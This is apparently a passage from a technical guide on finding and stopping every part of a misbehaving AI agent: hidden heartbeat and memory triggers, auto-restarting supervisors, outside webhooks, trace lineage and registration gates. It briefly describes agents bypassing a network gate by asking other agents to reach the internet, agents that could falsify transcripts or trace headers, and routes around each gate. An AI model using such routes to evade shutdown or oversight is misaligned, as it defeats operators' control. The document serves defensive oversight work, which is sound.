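Some assistants stay on all day and wake themselves to look for work. OpenClaw wakes every 30 minutes by default, in what its developers call a heartbeat, and might check an inbox or a calendar. These wake-ups create no task records, according to OpenClaw, so a technician who reads only the task history will miss them. Hermes, a similar assistant, can give a single conversation a recurring instruction, and Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* indicates that the instruction survives a restart.

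OpenClaw's ordinary scheduled jobs are easier to find, but a search can still miss some. In April 2026 OpenClaw kept them in a folder named "cron". It has since moved them to a database, so a script written for that folder would search the wrong place. The standard list also leaves out disabled jobs, which somebody could switch on again.

An agent's own notes can trigger its actions without appearing in any scheduler. As of January, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) told the agent by default to read a file called HEARTBEAT.md at each wake-up, if there was one, and consider outstanding tasks. A line in that file could make the agent act every half hour. OpenClaw has since moved recurring work into listed jobs, but it acknowledges that plain checklist items in the heartbeat's notes stay as text and create no job.

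Suppose the invoice agent's coordinator had also written "Invoice 4417 failed, try again this evening" in its notes. The technician removes the delayed message from the queue, so her list of triggers no longer contains any retries. But the next run, started at 02:00 or by a supplier's email, reads the note and tries the payment again. The note cannot start a run by itself, but any run that reads it may act on it, including one that a colleague starts to test whether the agent is fixed.

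For a time, OpenClaw could also infer follow-ups from conversation. If the agent said it would check on something after a change, the program could save that as a commitment and bring it up at a later wake-up, even though nobody had scheduled it. The feature was off by default, according to OpenClaw, which removed it in version 2026.8.1 and told users to create listed jobs instead. Another feature stores instructions that apply when somebody mentions a particular subject, such as a product launch. OpenClaw's *Standing intents* calls these "prospective memory" and notes that they do not schedule work for a clock time, so a list of scheduled jobs would not include them.

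To find such instructions, the technician has to identify and read every file and database table that a run loads when it starts. Searching for words like "retry" or "tomorrow" is quicker, but it would miss an instruction like "make sure Hendricks gets paid". If there is too much to read, she can set the old memory aside and start the next run with an empty one. The agent will also lose useful notes, so she should keep a copy of the old memory.

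### Programs that restart what somebody stopped

Some programs start again because a supervisor, which is another program, restarts them whenever they end, so that a crash at night does not leave a service down until morning. The supervisor usually treats a process that a technician has killed like one that has crashed. If systemd is set to restart the coordinator, a new coordinator may appear seconds after the technician kills the old one. She has to tell systemd to stop the service instead.

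Container clusters do the same on a larger scale. Kubernetes can keep a set number of containers running. MITRE ATT&CK lists this among the ways an intruder can stay in a cluster. If the technician deletes one container, Kubernetes starts a replacement, so the technician has to set the number to zero. Cloud providers offer groups of virtual machines that work the same way, replacing any machine that somebody deletes.

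One supervisor can have another above it. Some companies use a tool that compares the cluster with a saved configuration every few minutes and corrects any difference. If the saved configuration specifies three containers and the technician sets the number to zero, the tool will start three again. To prevent this, she has to edit the configuration or pause the tool first.

A task can also restart after the technician thinks she has stopped it. Anthropic explains that if a round of a self-timed Claude Code loop ends without the agent choosing its next wake-up or ending the loop, Claude Code wakes the agent once more about 20 minutes later. Restarting a program to clear a fault can revive a job too. According to OpenClaw, the program recovers an interrupted one-time job when it starts up, however overdue the job is, if its records prove that the job had not begun to deliver its result.

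After killing the last process, the technician should wait longer than the longest restart delay she knows of and then list the processes again. She should also list the triggers again, because an agent still running during her first search could have scheduled something after she looked.

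## Finding automations held by outside services

Even if the technician clears every scheduler on the invoice agent's machine, the agent will start again when the next supplier email arrives. The subscription that starts it is stored on the email provider's servers, so the technician won't find it by searching the company's own machines.

### Triggers on another company's servers

To set up a webhook, a company gives an outside service a web address and chooses which events the service should report. For example, Stripe, a payments company, sends a message to the address when a customer disputes a charge. A program at that address reads the message and may start an agent. The company's own machines show only a web server waiting for requests, and the server's settings may not show which services have the address.

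A subscription works in much the same way but covers changes to particular data, such as a mailbox or a calendar.

A connected-app grant is the permission behind an OAuth token. Once an employee has given it, the outside service can connect to the company's data on its own schedule. An AI meeting assistant might read a calendar every ten minutes on a timer that only its maker can see.

In a no-code tool such as Zapier or Microsoft's Power Automate, an employee builds an automation, often called a flow, by picking a trigger and some steps from menus. A flow might take each invoice from a mailbox, use an AI model to find the total and enter it in the accounting system. The whole flow can run on the tool provider's servers, so the company has no process to kill or receiving address to block.

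### Subscriptions that expire and webhooks that stay

Some services cancel a subscription unless a program keeps renewing it. Microsoft lets a subscription to an Outlook mailbox last up to seven days, or one day if the notifications include the messages' contents. Google's *Push Notifications* gives the same seven-day limit for Gmail and recommends renewing every day.

GitHub and Stripe set no such deadline. The webhook record in GitHub's *REST API endpoints for organization webhooks* has a creation date but no expiry date, and so does Stripe's record. Stripe does disable an address that has failed to respond properly for several days. GitHub apparently leaves such a webhook on and expects its owner to fix the problem, according to a user who answered the forum question *Does GitHub automatically disable webhooks if the request is not valid*.

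| Service | How long the trigger lasts | If the technician misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook mailbox | Seven days unless renewed | It ends within a week, if nothing renews it |
| Gmail mailbox | Seven days unless renewed | The same |
| GitHub webhook | Until somebody deactivates or deletes it | It can start runs for years |
| Stripe webhook | Until somebody disables it, or the address fails for several days | It can start runs for years if the address keeps working |

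How much a missed subscription costs depends on when a program last renewed it. Suppose each renewal gives it L more days and the program renews it every r days. If the program stops at a random moment, then:

average time left = L − r/2

A mailbox subscription renewed every day has an average of 6.5 days left before it expires, compared with 3.5 days if the program waited until the seventh day to renew it. Google's advice to renew daily makes a company less likely to miss an email, but a forgotten subscription then lasts almost the full week. At 20 batches per working day, the invoice agent could process about 90 more batches in that time. A forgotten webhook with the same traffic could start 5,000 batches a year.

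Microsoft tells developers to renew subscriptions well before they expire, so a well-built agent will have a job that does this, perhaps on a different machine. Until the technician stops that job, she should treat the subscription as permanent, despite its expiry date.

Expiry also has disadvantages for the company. If the renewing program breaks, invoices go unread and the email provider shows no error. Someone who investigates a month later may also find no trace of the subscription that started the runs. But expiring subscriptions are much safer when the company needs to stop an agent, because they limit the damage from an incomplete list.

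### Flows whose author has left

A no-code flow reaches other systems through connections that each store a login or an API key. When the flow's author leaves the company, the IT department disables their account, and steps that use the author's login should begin to fail. Steps that use an API key or a colleague's login keep working. A Power Automate flow can therefore keep running with no owner left in the company.

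Zapier can be harder to search, because an employee can open a personal account and connect it to the company's systems. The company's administrators cannot look inside that account, and disabling the employee's company login does not close it. If an automation in the account uses an API key for the accounting system, it can enter payments until somebody cancels the key.

Some flows fail only partly when their owner leaves. Suppose a clerk's flow reads the invoice mailbox with a colleague's login but enters payments with the clerk's own. After the clerk leaves, each new email still starts the flow, but it fails when it tries to enter the payment. If someone later sees the error and reconnects the accounting system, the payments resume. The easiest time to list an employee's flows is while the employee is still there to explain them.

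### A search in four steps

The technician should first get a list of webhooks, subscriptions and flows from every outside service the company uses. The contents of each list depend on how she signs in. Microsoft, for example, normally shows a program only the subscriptions that program created. To see every program's subscriptions for every user, she needs a Global Administrator's account and a program with a special read permission.

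On GitHub, she has to check the organisation's webhooks and then each repository's separately, which means at least 301 lists for a company with 300 repositories. These lists may still be incomplete, because users cannot list webhooks that connected apps have created. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for repository webhooks* says that the latest response may be blank if a webhook has delivered nothing for 30 days, so the field can be blank for a webhook that fires once a quarter.

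Next, she should search the company's own web logs for incoming calls. GitHub labels its calls "GitHub-Hookshot" and includes the webhook's ID number, which can reveal a webhook missing from the lists. Many web servers record the label by default but not the ID, so she may need to change a setting and wait for another call. The logs also won't show triggers that have not yet fired, or Gmail notifications that a program collects from Google instead of receiving as incoming calls.

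The third step is to look for services that nobody mentioned. The administrator pages for email, file storage and the customer database list the apps that employees have connected. Invoices and card statements may show a subscription to an automation tool, but free accounts won't appear there.

Finally, she should switch off each unwanted trigger at the service that holds it. Blocking the receiving address is useful in an emergency, but Google's messaging service and Stripe both resend notifications that the receiver does not confirm. If a colleague reopens the address the next morning, the delayed notifications could start the agent.

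A GitHub administrator can deactivate a webhook or delete it. As with disks and accounts, deactivating is safer, because deletion is irreversible and a deactivated webhook's record still shows where the calls went and which events triggered them.

### The invoice mailbox

Suppose the invoice company uses Outlook. If the technician uses her own account to list subscriptions, she sees only those created for her, probably none. If she uses the invoice agent's sign-in, she finds the agent's subscription but not one that another program may have on the same mailbox. With a Global Administrator's account and the right permission, she can see both.

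The entry shows the address that receives the notifications, who created the subscription and when it expires. The subscription expires at 02:00, exactly seven days after last night's job ran, which suggests that the nightly job renews it. She turns off that job first, because otherwise it might create a new subscription after she deletes the old one.

Deleting the subscription may be harder than finding it. In *graph api*, a discussion on Microsoft's support site, an administrator reports that they could list everyone's subscriptions but could not open one that another program had created. This is one user's experience. If the technician has the same problem, she can use the agent's own sign-in, since Microsoft lets programs delete subscriptions. The two keys she disabled at 16:10 do not affect that sign-in because they belong to the accounting system.

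She should then withdraw the agent's permission to read the mailbox, because a leftover copy of the agent could otherwise subscribe again. If she withdrew it before deleting the subscription, she might lose the access she needs to delete it. Microsoft lists a maximum delay of three minutes for new-email notifications, so she should wait a little longer than that before checking that nothing has started.

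### The Drift token theft

In August 2025, hundreds of companies had to find out what they had connected to Drift, an outside service that provides an AI chatbot for talking to potential customers on company websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held tokens that let Drift pass those conversations to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stole the tokens.

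*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the attack, reports that the intruders used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts from about August 8 to at least August 18. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The customers had given Drift permission to connect, so the intruders did not need a flaw in Salesforce.

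On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens connecting their services. Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift but did not mention the token theft, according to Krebs on Security (2025). It also indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Eight days later, Google warned customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. The intruders had already used some of these tokens on August 9 to read email in a small number of Google accounts. Krebs on Security reports that they also stole tokens for other services, including Slack, Amazon's storage service, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

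A complete list of a customer's Salesforce connections could therefore have missed the access that intruders had. *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise* reports that Elastic, a software company, found its Salesforce account unaffected but one employee's mailbox had been open to intruders through Drift's email feature. Larsen and colleagues told customers to look up their connections on Drift's settings page, so the most convenient list was held by the company from which the tokens had been stolen.

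SpyCloud, a security company, seems to have had a connection left over from an old contract. Its *Salesloft Drift Incident* describes the company as a former customer of Salesloft and Drift, yet SpyCloud still had a token to cancel, and the attack exposed some of its customer records. It then searched all its systems for other Drift connections and switched them off. Cancelling a contract with an outside service does not guarantee that the service loses its access.

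Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, learned on August 23 that the attack had affected it, six days after the intruders took its data (Cloudflare, 2025). It disconnected every outside service from Salesforce, not just Drift, then reconnected them one by one with new credentials. This interrupts useful work, but it also cuts off connections that nobody remembered to list. The cancellation on August 20 didn't depend on customers' lists either, because Salesforce and Salesloft could cut off Drift for all customers at once. But it left connections to other services in place, so customers still needed their own lists.

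### Agents that nobody has run for months

A forgotten connection can also start an agent that appears unused. Arrakis Security, which sells security software for agents, examined thousands of its customers' agents over 12 weeks. In its 2026 threat report, Arrakis found that 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days and 44% had not run in 180, according to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*. An unsigned webhook call from outside the company could still start about a quarter of the dormant agents.

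A signature is a code that the sender computes from the message and a shared secret so that the receiver can check who sent it. GitHub's webhooks can include one, but setting the secret is optional. Without such a check, anyone who learns the agent's web address may be able to start it, and the agent will use whatever credentials it still has. Arrakis found that 22.9% of all the agents had at least one unsecured trigger, a category that also includes agents that accept the same request twice.

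These figures come from a vendor's own customers, who may not resemble other companies. Some agents that count as dormant may be working as intended. An agent that runs quarterly, for example, has gone more than 60 days without running for about a third of each quarter. But quarterly schedules cannot explain the 44% that had not run in 180 days.

The share of dormant agents that outsiders could start is close to the share of all agents with an unsecured trigger, so dormant agents may not be much easier to start than active ones. The greater danger is that nobody expects them to run. Tal Baron, who heads Arrakis, says that in most companies nobody owns an agent that has fallen out of use. If the invoice company had an older version of its agent that last ran in March, a stranger's web request could still start it, even though the technician might find no process, schedule or recent login.

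## Tracing which task started which

A technician who has found every process, trigger and key on a machine still has to work out which of them belong to the faulty agent. Three processes called `python3` could be the invoice agent's subagents or somebody's sales report. She needs their lineage, the record of which task started which. She can also use lineage to trace from a part she has found to parts she has missed.

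The parent field in a registry entry holds one link of this kind. Distributed tracing collects such links automatically, across many programs and machines.

### Traces, spans and parents

Engineers developed distributed tracing to find out why large websites were slow. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system Google built for this. One web search could involve thousands of machines and many services run by different teams, so an engineer who saw a slow search often couldn't tell which service was at fault.

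A trace covers all the work that follows from one starting event, such as a search or a new batch of invoices. A span is the record of one piece of that work, with a name, a start time and an end time. Each span has its own ID and the ID of its parent, the span that started it. The first span, called the root, has no parent. All spans in a trace share a trace ID.

The links depend on context propagation, in which each task passes identifiers to every task it starts. When the invoice agent's coordinator begins a batch, it generates a trace ID and a span ID for itself and passes both to each subagent. A subagent generates its own span ID, records the coordinator's span as its parent, and passes the trace ID and its own span ID to whatever it starts. A separate program can join the links later, so the coordinator and subagents don't have to hold the whole tree.

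### The traceparent header

Programs from different suppliers can only do this if they use the same format. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes standards for the web, defined one in W3C's *Trace Context* (2021). The identifiers travel in a header, a line of information sent along with a web request:

`traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
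|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | The version of the format |
| Trace ID | `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | The whole trace, so it stays the same for every task |
| Parent ID | `b7ad6b7169203331` | The span that sent this request |
| Flags | `01` | `01` if the sender may have recorded its span, `00` if it did not |

A program that receives this header keeps the trace ID but replaces the parent ID with the ID of its current span before sending its own requests. According to W3C, a revised version of the standard adds a second flag, which marks trace IDs generated at random. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) shows that this version was still a late draft in August 2025.

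The header doesn't include the agent's name or owner, and the standard forbids putting personal information in it. To find them, the technician has to look up the trace ID elsewhere, ideally in a registry of runs. She also can't treat the header as proof of where a request came from. W3C warns that an attacker could forge trace IDs to make monitoring data unusable, and an agent that can falsify its own transcript could presumably falsify a header too.

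### Following one invoice batch

Suppose a supplier's email starts a batch at 15:35. This table shows some of the resulting spans, with their IDs shortened to two characters.

| Span | Parent | Task | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | None | Coordinator takes the batch | 15:35 |
| b2 | a1 | Subagent 1 | 15:36 |
| c3 | a1 | Subagent 2 | 15:36 |
| d4 | a1 | Subagent 3 | 15:36 |
| e5 | c3 | Subagent 2 tries to enter invoice 4417 | 15:40 |
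| f6 | a1 | Coordinator queues the retry | 15:40 |
| a7 | f6 | The retry starts a new coordinator | 21:40 |

A program can rebuild the tree from these records in any order:

1. Collect every span with the same trace ID and index them by span ID.
2. Look up each span's parent ID in the index.
3. If the parent is there, attach the span below it. If the span has no parent ID, mark it as a root. If it has a parent ID that is not in the index, mark a break.
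4. Start at the root, follow the links downwards and count the spans reached.

The records fit together if they have one root and no breaks, and step 4 reaches every span. The work grows in proportion to the number of spans, so this check is practical even for a trace with thousands of them.

With all seven records, the technician can go from the wrong payment to the subagent that entered it, up to the coordinator, and down to the retry. But she needs the tree at 16:05, when she kills the coordinator, and much of it may still be missing. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source project for collecting traces, normally sends a span's record only when the span ends. Of the spans above, only e5 and f6 have ended by then. The algorithm marks two breaks because c3 and a1 are not in the index, so she can at least tell that two unrecorded tasks exist or did exist. Subagents 1 and 3 leave no sign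 in these records until they finish, or until something they started does.

For stopping agents, the software should write one record before each task starts and another when it ends. A task with a start record but no end record may still be running. The root task's status is a poor substitute for these records because a parent can finish before its children. Sigelman and colleagues found many programs at Google that returned a result while work they had started was still running.

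A missing parent reveals a break only if the child received an identifier. Under the standard, if a request arrives without the header, the receiver creates a new trace ID. The child becomes the root of a second trace, and both trees look complete. Dapr, a toolkit for connecting programs, also creates a new trace ID when the header is missing, according to its *W3C trace context overview*.

The technician can look for missing parent links by listing all the roots and matching each with a known trigger. If a trace begins at 16:20 and no schedule, email or user request explains it, the link to the task's parent is probably missing. She can also miss a task at the bottom of the tree, because if it never reports and has no children, no record refers to it. The best protection is for the parent to record each task it starts.

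### How many tasks stay linked

Suppose each task starts three others, down to four levels below the root, and each hand-over of the identifier succeeds 98% of the time.

| Level | Tasks | Chance that a task is linked to the root | Expected number linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 98% | 2.9 |
| 2 | 9 | 96% | 8.6 |
| 3 | 27 | 94% | 25.4 |
| 4 | 81 | 92% | 74.7 |

At level k there are 3^k tasks, and a task there is linked only if k hand-overs in a row succeeded, so:

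expected number linked = 1 + 3(0.98) + 3²(0.98²) + 3³(0.98³) + 3⁴(0.98⁴) ≈ 113

There are 121 tasks in all, so about eight are lost. The number lost depends heavily on where the break happens, ranging from one task for a failed hand-over at the bottom to 40 for one just below the root.

The technician wants all 121, though 113 would be enough for an engineer studying slow responses. If each hand-over succeeds 98% of the time, the chance that all 120 succeed is 0.98^120, or about 9%. To raise that to 95%, each hand-over would have to succeed about 99.96% of the time.

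These figures assume that hand-overs fail independently. In practice, hand-overs of the same kind mostly fail together. For example, either every message through a certain queue loses its identifier or none does. This makes the losses larger but also easier to find, since an engineer can send one test task through each kind of hand-over and check whether the tree stays connected.

### Where the identifier gets lost

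A queue stores only what the sender puts in the message. If the coordinator queues just an invoice number, the retry at 21:40 starts a new trace and a7 appears as a root. Batches also lose links. If the nightly job collects leftover invoices from six earlier runs, it can record only one of its six parents. Sigelman and colleagues had this problem with grouped requests, where one request appeared responsible for all the work. OpenTelemetry allows extra links from a span to other spans, but a developer has to add them.

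An agent can't attach a web header to a shell command. It can put the identifier in an environment variable, a named value that child processes inherit, but an ordinary command-line program will ignore it. If that program contacts another service, its request won't have a traceparent header.

A scheduled task can run hours or months after it was created, and its line in a cron table contains nothing about the run that added it. Google solved a related problem with deferred tasks in its programs by having its common software library store the creator's identifiers with each task. An agent's scheduler could likewise save the trace ID of the run that created each job.

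Outside services may discard the trace ID or never receive it. The ID won't carry over from an email sent to a supplier into the supplier's reply. W3C also lets a service start a new trace for privacy reasons, although it asks suppliers to do this as little as possible.

The chain can break inside the company if it uses a second agent framework (the ready-made code on which developers build an agent). If one framework does not pass on the header when it calls the other, the technician gets two unconnected trees, even if each framework traces its own agents well. According to OpenTelemetry, somebody has to find suitable places in each framework's code to add the tracing, then test it and maintain it as the framework changes.

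The hardest break to repair occurs when one agent acts on a message another agent wrote. If one agent writes "Hendricks still hasn't been paid" in a shared channel and a second agent acts on it, neither has called the other, so there is no request to attach a header to. The same applies to a note in an agent's memory. If the 02:00 run acts on the coordinator's note about invoice 4417, its trace will show the schedule as its origin, with no link to the afternoon's batch. The software that stores messages could record which spans wrote and read each one, but if an agent read 50 messages and acted on one, the record would show 50 possible causes.

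These breaks were easier to avoid at Google than at most companies, because nearly all its programs used the same few libraries to communicate and to schedule work. Engineers could add tracing to those libraries with under 1,000 lines of C++ and under 800 lines of Java. Even so, they had to repair 73 applications by hand to pass the identifiers on, and a few programs used communication methods that Dapper did not support. Sigelman and colleagues estimated that nearly every process at Google supported tracing, but they could not give the exact share because the tracing system cannot detect a process that produces no trace. A company whose agents use several frameworks will have more gaps and will find them just as hard to count.

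### Why sampling fails for a stop list

Dapper also left most requests untraced. Tracing every request in a Google web search cluster raised the average response time by 16.3%, while tracing one request in 1,024 caused no measurable slowdown. The first production version used the lower rate everywhere.

Sampling worked well for studying performance. In a busy service, any pattern worth noticing happens thousands of times, so a small sample will contain examples of it, and an engineer can work out why searches are slow without seeing every slow search.

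A stop list is the written list of everything that must be off before a system counts as stopped, so it can't be built from a sample of typical runs. The invoice agent's coordinator runs 5,365 times a year. Sampling one run in 1,024 would record about five of them, and the chance that this afternoon's batch is among those five is about 0.1%.

Google's engineers were already changing the method so that quieter services would record a larger share of their requests, and they thought a service with dozens of requests a second could trace them all. The invoice agent is far quieter than that. A Dapper span took up 426 bytes on average, so if each of the agent's 21,460 runs a year made 100 tool calls, a year's spans would take up less than 1 GB. Spans that include whole prompts are much bigger, but tracing lineage only requires the IDs, a name and the times, so a company can keep those for every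 span and store only a sample of the prompts.

It also has to check how its software handles the flag at the end of the traceparent header. The standard recommends that receivers follow the sender's setting, so one program near the root that samples at one in 1,024 can switch off recording for nearly everything below it. Some systems wait until each trace is finished and keep it only if it was slow or failed. That method would probably discard the traces of an agent that enters wrong amounts quickly and without triggering an error.

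Sampled traces can still help with preparation. Google used them to work out which services depended on which, because its configuration files could not show this. A few months of sampled traces would show the kinds of task the invoice agent usually starts, though they could easily miss a task that runs only once a quarter.

Complete records can also arrive too late. Half of Dapper's data reached the central store within 15 seconds, but about a quarter of the time, the slowest 2% could take many hours. Engineers who needed recent traces sooner could read them directly from the machines that produced them, which is a useful feature to copy.

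### OpenTelemetry's names for agent activity

Greptime (2026) points out that general tracing tools had standard spans for web requests and database queries but none for starting an agent. Without agreed names, one team might call that span "run" and another "agent_task", so a single search would not find all the agents.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* proposes common names for these spans. A `create_agent` span records someone setting up an agent, usually at a remote service. An `invoke_agent` span records a request for an agent to do something, and an `execute_tool` span records the use of a tool. To count runs, the technician would start with the `invoke_agent` spans.

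A later version adds a span for a whole workflow and distinguishes agents at a remote service from agents inside the calling program, according to OpenTelemetry. Subagents running inside the coordinator's process can therefore each have their own span, even though they share a workload identity.

The conventions always require only the type of operation and the AI provider on these spans. The agent's ID, name and version are required only when they are available or apply, so a span can follow the conventions and still leave the technician unsure which agent ran. These fields also don't show who authorised the work, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes recording for each agent instance.

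OpenTelemetry still gives the conventions the status "Development", so the names may change. Datadog's *Open Source Hub* reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and TrueFoundry (2026) reports that this repository had no official release by August 21. OpenTelemetry also told developers of existing tracing software not to switch to newer names by default. This avoids breaking customers' reports, but a company may have old and new names in use together, so its technician should search for both. The links between tasks are less likely to be affected, because trace IDs and parent IDs belong to the general tracing system and do not depend on the names for agents.

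### Lineage that needs no help from the program

An operating system starts every process on its machine, so it can record which process started which even when the agent's developers have added no tracing. Linux stores the number of each process's parent. But when a parent exits, the process table lists its orphaned children under a new parent and no longer shows what started them. The technician erased this record for three processes by killing the coordinator first. She should have saved a copy of the process table beforehand.

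A process group lets a user stop all the processes of one command together. The group keeps its number even if the first process ends. However, any process in it can leave by starting a new group, and background programs often do.

Control groups are harder to leave, though a process with administrator rights can move itself to another group. Linux puts a new process in the same control group as its parent, and the process stays there if the parent ends. Systemd uses these groups to stop services, so an administrator who runs the invoice agent as a systemd service can list its orphaned subagents, but the group does not show which process started which.

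Neither kind of group includes work that an agent passes to a program already running. If the agent adds a cron job, cron starts the process later, so the process is cron's child and belongs to cron's group or a new one. The same happens when an agent asks a container service to start a container. An agent can do this during normal work, without trying to hide.

A log of events in the kernel (the core of the operating system) records each process as it starts, along with its parent. This record remains after the parent ends, and the log may also show the command that added the cron job. But the log has no entries from before somebody switched it on, and it can drop events when the machine is very busy. It also shows that `bash` started `python3` but not which invoice the agent was working on. Sigelman and colleagues found it hard to connect kernel events with traces in a general way. A company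 can make that easier by giving each run its own control group or container, with the run's ID in its name.

Kubernetes tracks lineage across a whole cluster with owner references. An object's owner reference identifies the object it belongs to. A CronJob owns the jobs it creates, and each job owns its pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs containers). Deleting the CronJob also deletes its jobs and their pods, unless the administrator chooses to keep them. Kubernetes fills in owner references for objects that its own controllers create, but a job that an agent creates directly has none unless the agent's code supplies it.

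| Method | What it links | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Trace context | Tasks on any machine, if each program passes the identifier on | Links at any hand-over that drops the identifier |
| Parent process number | A process and its parent | The original parent, once it ends |
| Process group | Processes of one command | Processes that start a new group |
| Control group | Processes of one service or container | The order of starts, and work passed to other services |
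| Kernel event log | Every recorded process start and its parent | The purpose, earlier starts, and subagents inside one process |
| Kubernetes owner reference | Objects in one cluster | Objects created without a reference, and processes inside a container |

Only trace context can separate subagents that share a process or follow a task from one machine to another without further matching. The kernel's records are better when the program is badly written or uncooperative. The two fail for different reasons, so the technician can check one against the other. If the coordinator's control group contains five processes and the trace accounts for four, she should find out what the fifth is before she kills anything.

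## Making registration a condition of running

Every search described so far begins after something has started, so the technician has to work out what it is while it runs. A company can avoid much of this work with a gate, a check that denies unregistered runs something they need, such as a machine, a model or a login.

Gates make a missing entry less dangerous. Normally nobody thinks to stop an unlisted run. If the gates work, that run can do very little, and each refusal leaves a log entry that shows the technician where to look. She can then worry less about whether the list is complete and more about whether anything can bypass the gates.

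### Four places for a gate

| Gate | How it works | What it catches | Who can go round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The company's cluster or cloud account refuses to start the program | Runs that need a company machine | Anyone with a laptop, or an agent that starts subagents inside its own process |
| Model access | A gateway holds the key to the model provider and forwards requests only from registered runs | Agents anywhere that use the company's model account | Anyone with a private subscription or a model on their own machine |
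| Credentials | The login service issues tokens only to registered runs | Runs that act on protected systems | Anyone with an old key or an employee's login |
| Network | A proxy forwards outgoing traffic only from registered runs | Runs on the company's network that contact outside services | Anyone on a home connection, or an agent that asks another agent for help |

A compute gate checks a run once, when it starts, so it cannot stop a run that goes wrong later. An agent has to call its model before each new step, so a model gate can stop it partway through. But any ordinary program that the agent has already launched will keep running, because it doesn't need a model.

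A credential gate is the best protection against a particular kind of harm, because an agent that cannot log in to the accounting system, for example, cannot enter payments, wherever it runs and whichever model it uses. A company that can set up only one gate should probably put it in front of the system where a faulty agent would do the most damage.

Agents can bypass a network gate without human help. In ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*, Tanel Tammet, a professor at Tallinn University of Technology, describes this happening before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The agents had no internet access, but they could exchange messages, and they used other agents to search the internet for them.

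Several gates together stop more unregistered runs than a single gate does, but the gain is smaller than their individual rates suggest. Suppose a compute gate stops 90% of unregistered runs, a model gate 80% and a credential gate 70%. If their misses were independent, only 0.6% of the runs would get past all three (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3). In practice, more get through because the same runs tend to escape every gate. For example, the small agent on the finance laptop needs no company machine and already has the test key. If its owner also pays for a private model subscription, none of the three gates will stop it.

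### Registering one invoice batch

*MAGIQ* (2026), a proposed security system for networks of agents, includes a registration procedure. A user names an agent, gives its device and network address, creates keys for it and signs these details. The provider of the system checks them, stores an entry and returns a signed record, which the user keeps for use when the agent contacts other agents. This ties the agent to a person and a device, but it happens once per agent. The invoice company also has to register each run, which it could do like this:

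1. At 15:35 a supplier's email arrives. The program that starts coordinators asks the registry for a run ID. It gives the agent's ID, the trigger, the machine, the model version, the access the run needs and an expected end of 16:05.
2. The registry checks that the agent's entry is active, that the mailbox subscription is one of its listed triggers, and that its owner still works at the company. It also checks the machine, which a workload identity can prove.
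3. The registry records the start and issues a signed run ID that expires after ten minutes. The harness renews the ID until the batch ends.
4. The harness presents the ID each time it calls the model or asks for a token for the accounting system. The gate checks the signature and the expiry time.
5. The coordinator requests a separate ID for each subagent and gives its own as the parent. No subagent can get more access than the coordinator has. When the coordinator queues the retry at 15:40, it registers that too, as a trigger.
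6. When the batch ends, the harness reports this to the registry. The registry closes the coordinator's entry once every subagent has also reported.

When the clerk raises the alarm at 16:00, the technician suspends the agent in the registry without first having to find the retry, the nightly job or the mailbox subscription. These triggers can still try to start a coordinator, but no new coordinator will get a run ID. She still has to remove any unwanted triggers before somebody reactivates the agent.

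Runs already in progress lose their access when their current IDs expire. If the harness renews each ID only as it runs out, they lose it within ten minutes, and after five on average. Tokens for the accounting system must expire just as quickly, or a subagent could keep entering payments with a one-hour token.

Giving IDs a shorter expiry stops a faulty agent sooner, but it makes healthy agents more dependent on the registry. If IDs last ten minutes and the harness renews each one halfway through, healthy agents can keep running through a five-minute registry outage. If IDs last only one minute, the same outage would stop them all.

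A program that needs only a processor can keep running after its ID expires, so an expired ID does not prove that the run has ended. If a run never reports its end, the registry should mark it "unknown" until somebody checks the machine.

The signature lets a gate check an ID without contacting the registry. But a copied ID would also pass, so the company should tie each ID to a secret key that only its run holds.

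### The gate in Kubernetes

Kubernetes already has a compute gate that companies can adapt, called admission control, which blocks any workload that does not meet stated conditions. Requests to create something on the cluster go to a central program, the API server. According to the Kubernetes manual, the check runs after the server has confirmed who is asking and what they may do, but before it stores the new object. A pod that fails the check is never stored, so the cluster does not start it.

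A company can write its own checker and have the Kubernetes API server call it through a webhook. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, some checkers can change a request before others accept or reject the result. One checker could therefore attach a run ID to each new pod, and another could reject any pod without a valid ID.

If the company checks only CronJobs, it checks the invoice agent's nightly schedule once, when somebody creates it, and never checks the runs that the schedule starts. Checking pods instead covers every nightly run. Neither rule covers subagents that start inside a pod already running. Pods that started before the company introduced the rule also keep running, so the company still has to search for them on the first day.

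A pod may not start even after a checker approves it, because another checker may refuse it or the server may lose power before storing it. If the checker records a start whenever it approves a request, the registry will slowly fill with runs that never existed. Kubernetes requires checkers that write such records to have a way to regularly compare them with what exists.

#### When the checker is down

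If a checker doesn't respond within ten seconds, the API server refuses the request by default, but an administrator can set it to allow the request instead. Suppose the invoice agent ran on a cluster, with each of its 21,460 yearly runs in its own pod, and the checker was available 99.9% of the time. The company could expect about 21 runs a year to be refused under the default setting, or to go unchecked under the other.

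Refusing requests can turn a small fault into a large outage. In *Lesson in Kubelings*, a training exercise from iximiuz Labs, the checker becomes unreachable and the server refuses every change the checker was supposed to review, including the repair. The hosting company SysEleven has had a related problem. Its *custom webhooks* reports that failing checks can congest the API server until unrelated requests time out, including attempts to fix the fault.

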